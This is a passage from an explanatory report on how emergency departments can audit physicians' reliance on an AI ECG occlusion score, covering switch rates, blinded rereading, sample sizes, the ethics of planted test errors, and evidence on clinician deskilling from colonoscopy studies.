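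Physicians accepted 47% of the errors in the 77 patients for whom the researchers could find the physician's own interpretation. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't find it for the other 12 patients. If physicians also accepted those 12 errors, the share would be 54% of all 89. Hospital physicians may do better, as they corrected 76% and 85% of such errors in two other studies that this one cites.

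Nobody knows how many of the 36 uncorrected errors came from deference, since some of the tracings were hard to read and physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided. The researchers reviewed patient records only where the software had been wrong, so they don't know how often physicians changed a correct diagnosis. They also started from positive readings, so they couldn't count the patients whose fibrillation both the software and the physician missed.

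*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic ECG readings for 526 Polish patients with readings by cardiologists who hadn't seen the automatic ones. About 39% of the automatic readings were wrong, although the paper gives the number of errors as 208 in one place and 193 in another. Among the 193, the software missed ischaemic changes in 43 and falsely reported them in 31.

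The gap between this 39% and the 31% from Los Angeles doesn't show that physicians correct too little, because the two figures come from different software, patients and definitions of an error. Kraik and colleagues also measured only the machine's mistakes, not what the treating physicians did about them. Even if a single hospital's error rate and override rate were both 35%, its physicians might be changing the wrong readings.

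### Setting up the audit

An audit should start before the score goes live. For about six months, the department can run the model without showing anyone its output, so care doesn't change, while physicians record their readings as they will after deployment. At the Swedish rates, this period would include about 95 occlusions. The department could use the results to measure how well the model works locally and how well physicians read ECGs without it.

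*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and examining changes from correct to incorrect as well as the beneficial ones. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, add that a hospital must be able to link what the clinician saw to what they did and what happened to the patient. Their framework is still untested. For an OMI score, the log needs:

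- The physician's unaided answer, with the times at which they opened the tracing and recorded it.
- The score, the model version, and whether and when an alert appeared.
- The physician's response to the alert, separate from the cardiologist's.
- The final decision, including any repeat ECG.
- The outcome, from angiography, troponin, later visits and deaths, if possible including those at other hospitals.

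The outcome, whether the patient had an occlusion, is the hardest item to collect. Most patients without an alert never have angiography, so the department must look for missed occlusions among those who had a late angiogram, a very high troponin or a return visit. A panel that doesn't know the score should decide which of them had an occlusion on the first day. The count will still leave out patients who went home and never came back.

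Two experienced readers should then reread the first ECG of every patient with a missed occlusion, without seeing the score or the outcome. They should receive these tracings mixed with a random sample of others, because readers who know that every patient had an occlusion are more likely to see signs of one. The next table shows how to interpret their findings.

| Blinded readers | Physician's first answer | What happened next | Likely explanation |
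|---|---|---|---|
| See no sign | No sign | No alert, waited for troponin | The ECG didn't show the occlusion |
| See a sign | No sign | No alert, waited for troponin | The physician misread or rushed the tracing |
| See a sign | Unsure | No alert, no repeat ECG | The physician may have taken the silence as reassurance |
| See a sign | No sign | Dismissed a correct alert | Under-reliance |

Reviewing one tracing can't establish whether a physician deferred to the model, since a reviewer with no other patients will often see more than a busy physician did. Comparing miss rates with those from the silent period is more informative. If physicians missed 20% of the visible occlusions then and miss 35% now, they have probably started to rely on the alert to catch them.

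The department should also compare switch rates (how often physicians change their first answer to the model's) for correct and false alerts, and break them down by experience, shift and model version. Shift mattered little in Los Angeles, where physicians changed 32% of readings outside normal hours and 30% within them, but model version matters more. If physicians override fewer alerts after the manufacturer updates the model, the department can run both versions on the same stored ECGs to see how much the model's advice has changed.

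A simpler method tracks only how often clinicians agree with the model. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) had eight readers at two British hospital trusts accept or reject an AI's findings on stored chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, which the team interpreted as possible automation bias. The readers could also have learned that the AI was usually right, and the two explanations can't be distinguished without reference diagnoses. Rising agreement is therefore a good reason to start rereading cases, but it doesn't establish automation bias by itself. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform.

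### When occlusions are rare

A random sample of 300 patients without an alert would include only about three of the 91 occlusions the model would miss in a year, so the audit has to work backwards from confirmed occlusions.

Even if the log includes every occlusion, one department sees too few cases to detect a change in deference quickly. Suppose physicians recognise 40% of the occlusions that the model misses, and this falls to 30% as they grow used to the alerts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the department would need about 356 patients whose occlusions the model missed from before the fall, and another 356 from after it. Collecting each group would take nearly four years. Ten departments that pooled their data could collect each group in five months.

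Switch rates are easier to estimate because false alerts count too. If physicians had first recorded "no sign" before 40 of the year's correct alerts and 80 of the false ones, and then called the team for 30 of the correct alerts and 40 of the false ones, the switch rates would be 75% and 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the 25-point gap runs from about 8 to 42 points. One year of data would therefore be enough to show that these physicians can tell correct alerts from false ones to some extent, but not whether junior physicians are worse at it. With half of the alerts going to each group, the gap would have to differ by about 35 points between juniors and seniors for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With perhaps six such alerts per physician, differences between individual rates would mostly reflect chance, and so would any ranking of staff based on them.

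Some signs of deference can be seen even in patients without an occlusion. A physician who answers "unsure" should normally repeat the ECG. If physicians did so for 80% of unsure readings in the silent period, but only 60% once they knew an alert would have appeared if the model had flagged the ECG, the missing alert is probably reassuring them. With a few hundred unsure readings in each period, a fall of that size would be clear within a year. The fall would matter even if none of these patients had an occlusion, because the US indications tell clinicians not to modify standard care after a negative result.

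### Planting errors in live care

Experiments test deference by planting wrong advice, which is very hard to justify with real patients. If the department suppressed one alert in 20 to see whether physicians would find the occlusion themselves, it would hide about five correct alerts a year. Each hidden alert could delay a patient's treatment by hours, and five cases would be too few to learn much from. Planted false alerts could send healthy people for angiography. Patients having a heart attack can't give meaningful consent to either.

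A safer audit can use the unaided readings that physicians already make in the two minutes before an alert appears, and the wrong advice that the model gives on its own. Physicians can also read stored ECGs with planted errors in a training session, knowing that it is a test but not which scores are wrong. They will probably check more carefully there than at work, so a bad result is worrying but a good one is only weakly reassuring.

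A hospital could insert a stored ECG into the live queue and reveal the test as soon as the physician answers. Airport scanners use a similar method, inserting images of fictitious weapons. This would capture more natural behaviour, but it takes attention from real patients, and a physician might call the team before learning that the ECG was a test. Staff should at least know that such tests happen.

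### Do physicians lose the skill?

Clinicians who defer to AI for long enough may become worse at reading without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that used AI on some days but not others. Before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In about the first three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

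With AI, endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies. A comparison limited to the period after AI was introduced would have shown a three-point gain from using it, although detection was no better than before its introduction. The same could happen in a hospital that tests an ECG score by hiding it on alternate days. If physicians read ECGs less accurately on those days than they did before the score was introduced, the score will look more useful than it is.

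The study wasn't randomised between the two periods, and critics have offered other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the endoscopists may have been more rushed, because the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test whether they were rushed. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change.

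Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the result doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also differ in that the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days and may have stayed in the habit of waiting for its marks.

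The Polish situation is more relevant to ECG triage because a department that buys a risk score will keep using it, and will need physicians who can read ECGs without it when the software fails or the model misses an occlusion.

Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who trained with it later did better in independent practice, though the study included only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, whose author searched the literature up to August 2026, bases its case for lost skill on the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues alone. Budzyń and colleagues describe that study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter is titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure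 to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

No published study seems to have measured whether physicians read ECGs worse after using a machine-learning score. The closest evidence is clinicians' opinions. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, one British clinician feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation", and another reported worries about juniors who had never worked without AI. A before-and-after study would struggle to establish a baseline, because ECG machines have printed their own readings for decades and few physicians have ever worked without them.

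Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule practice with the system off. Turning alerts off for a week in an emergency department would withhold about two correct alerts, so the practice should use stored tracings. Asking physicians for a first answer on every live ECG before the alert appears also keeps them reading unaided, provided they don't just tap "no sign" and wait. The recorded times and the blinded rereading would show whether they are skipping the reading in this way.
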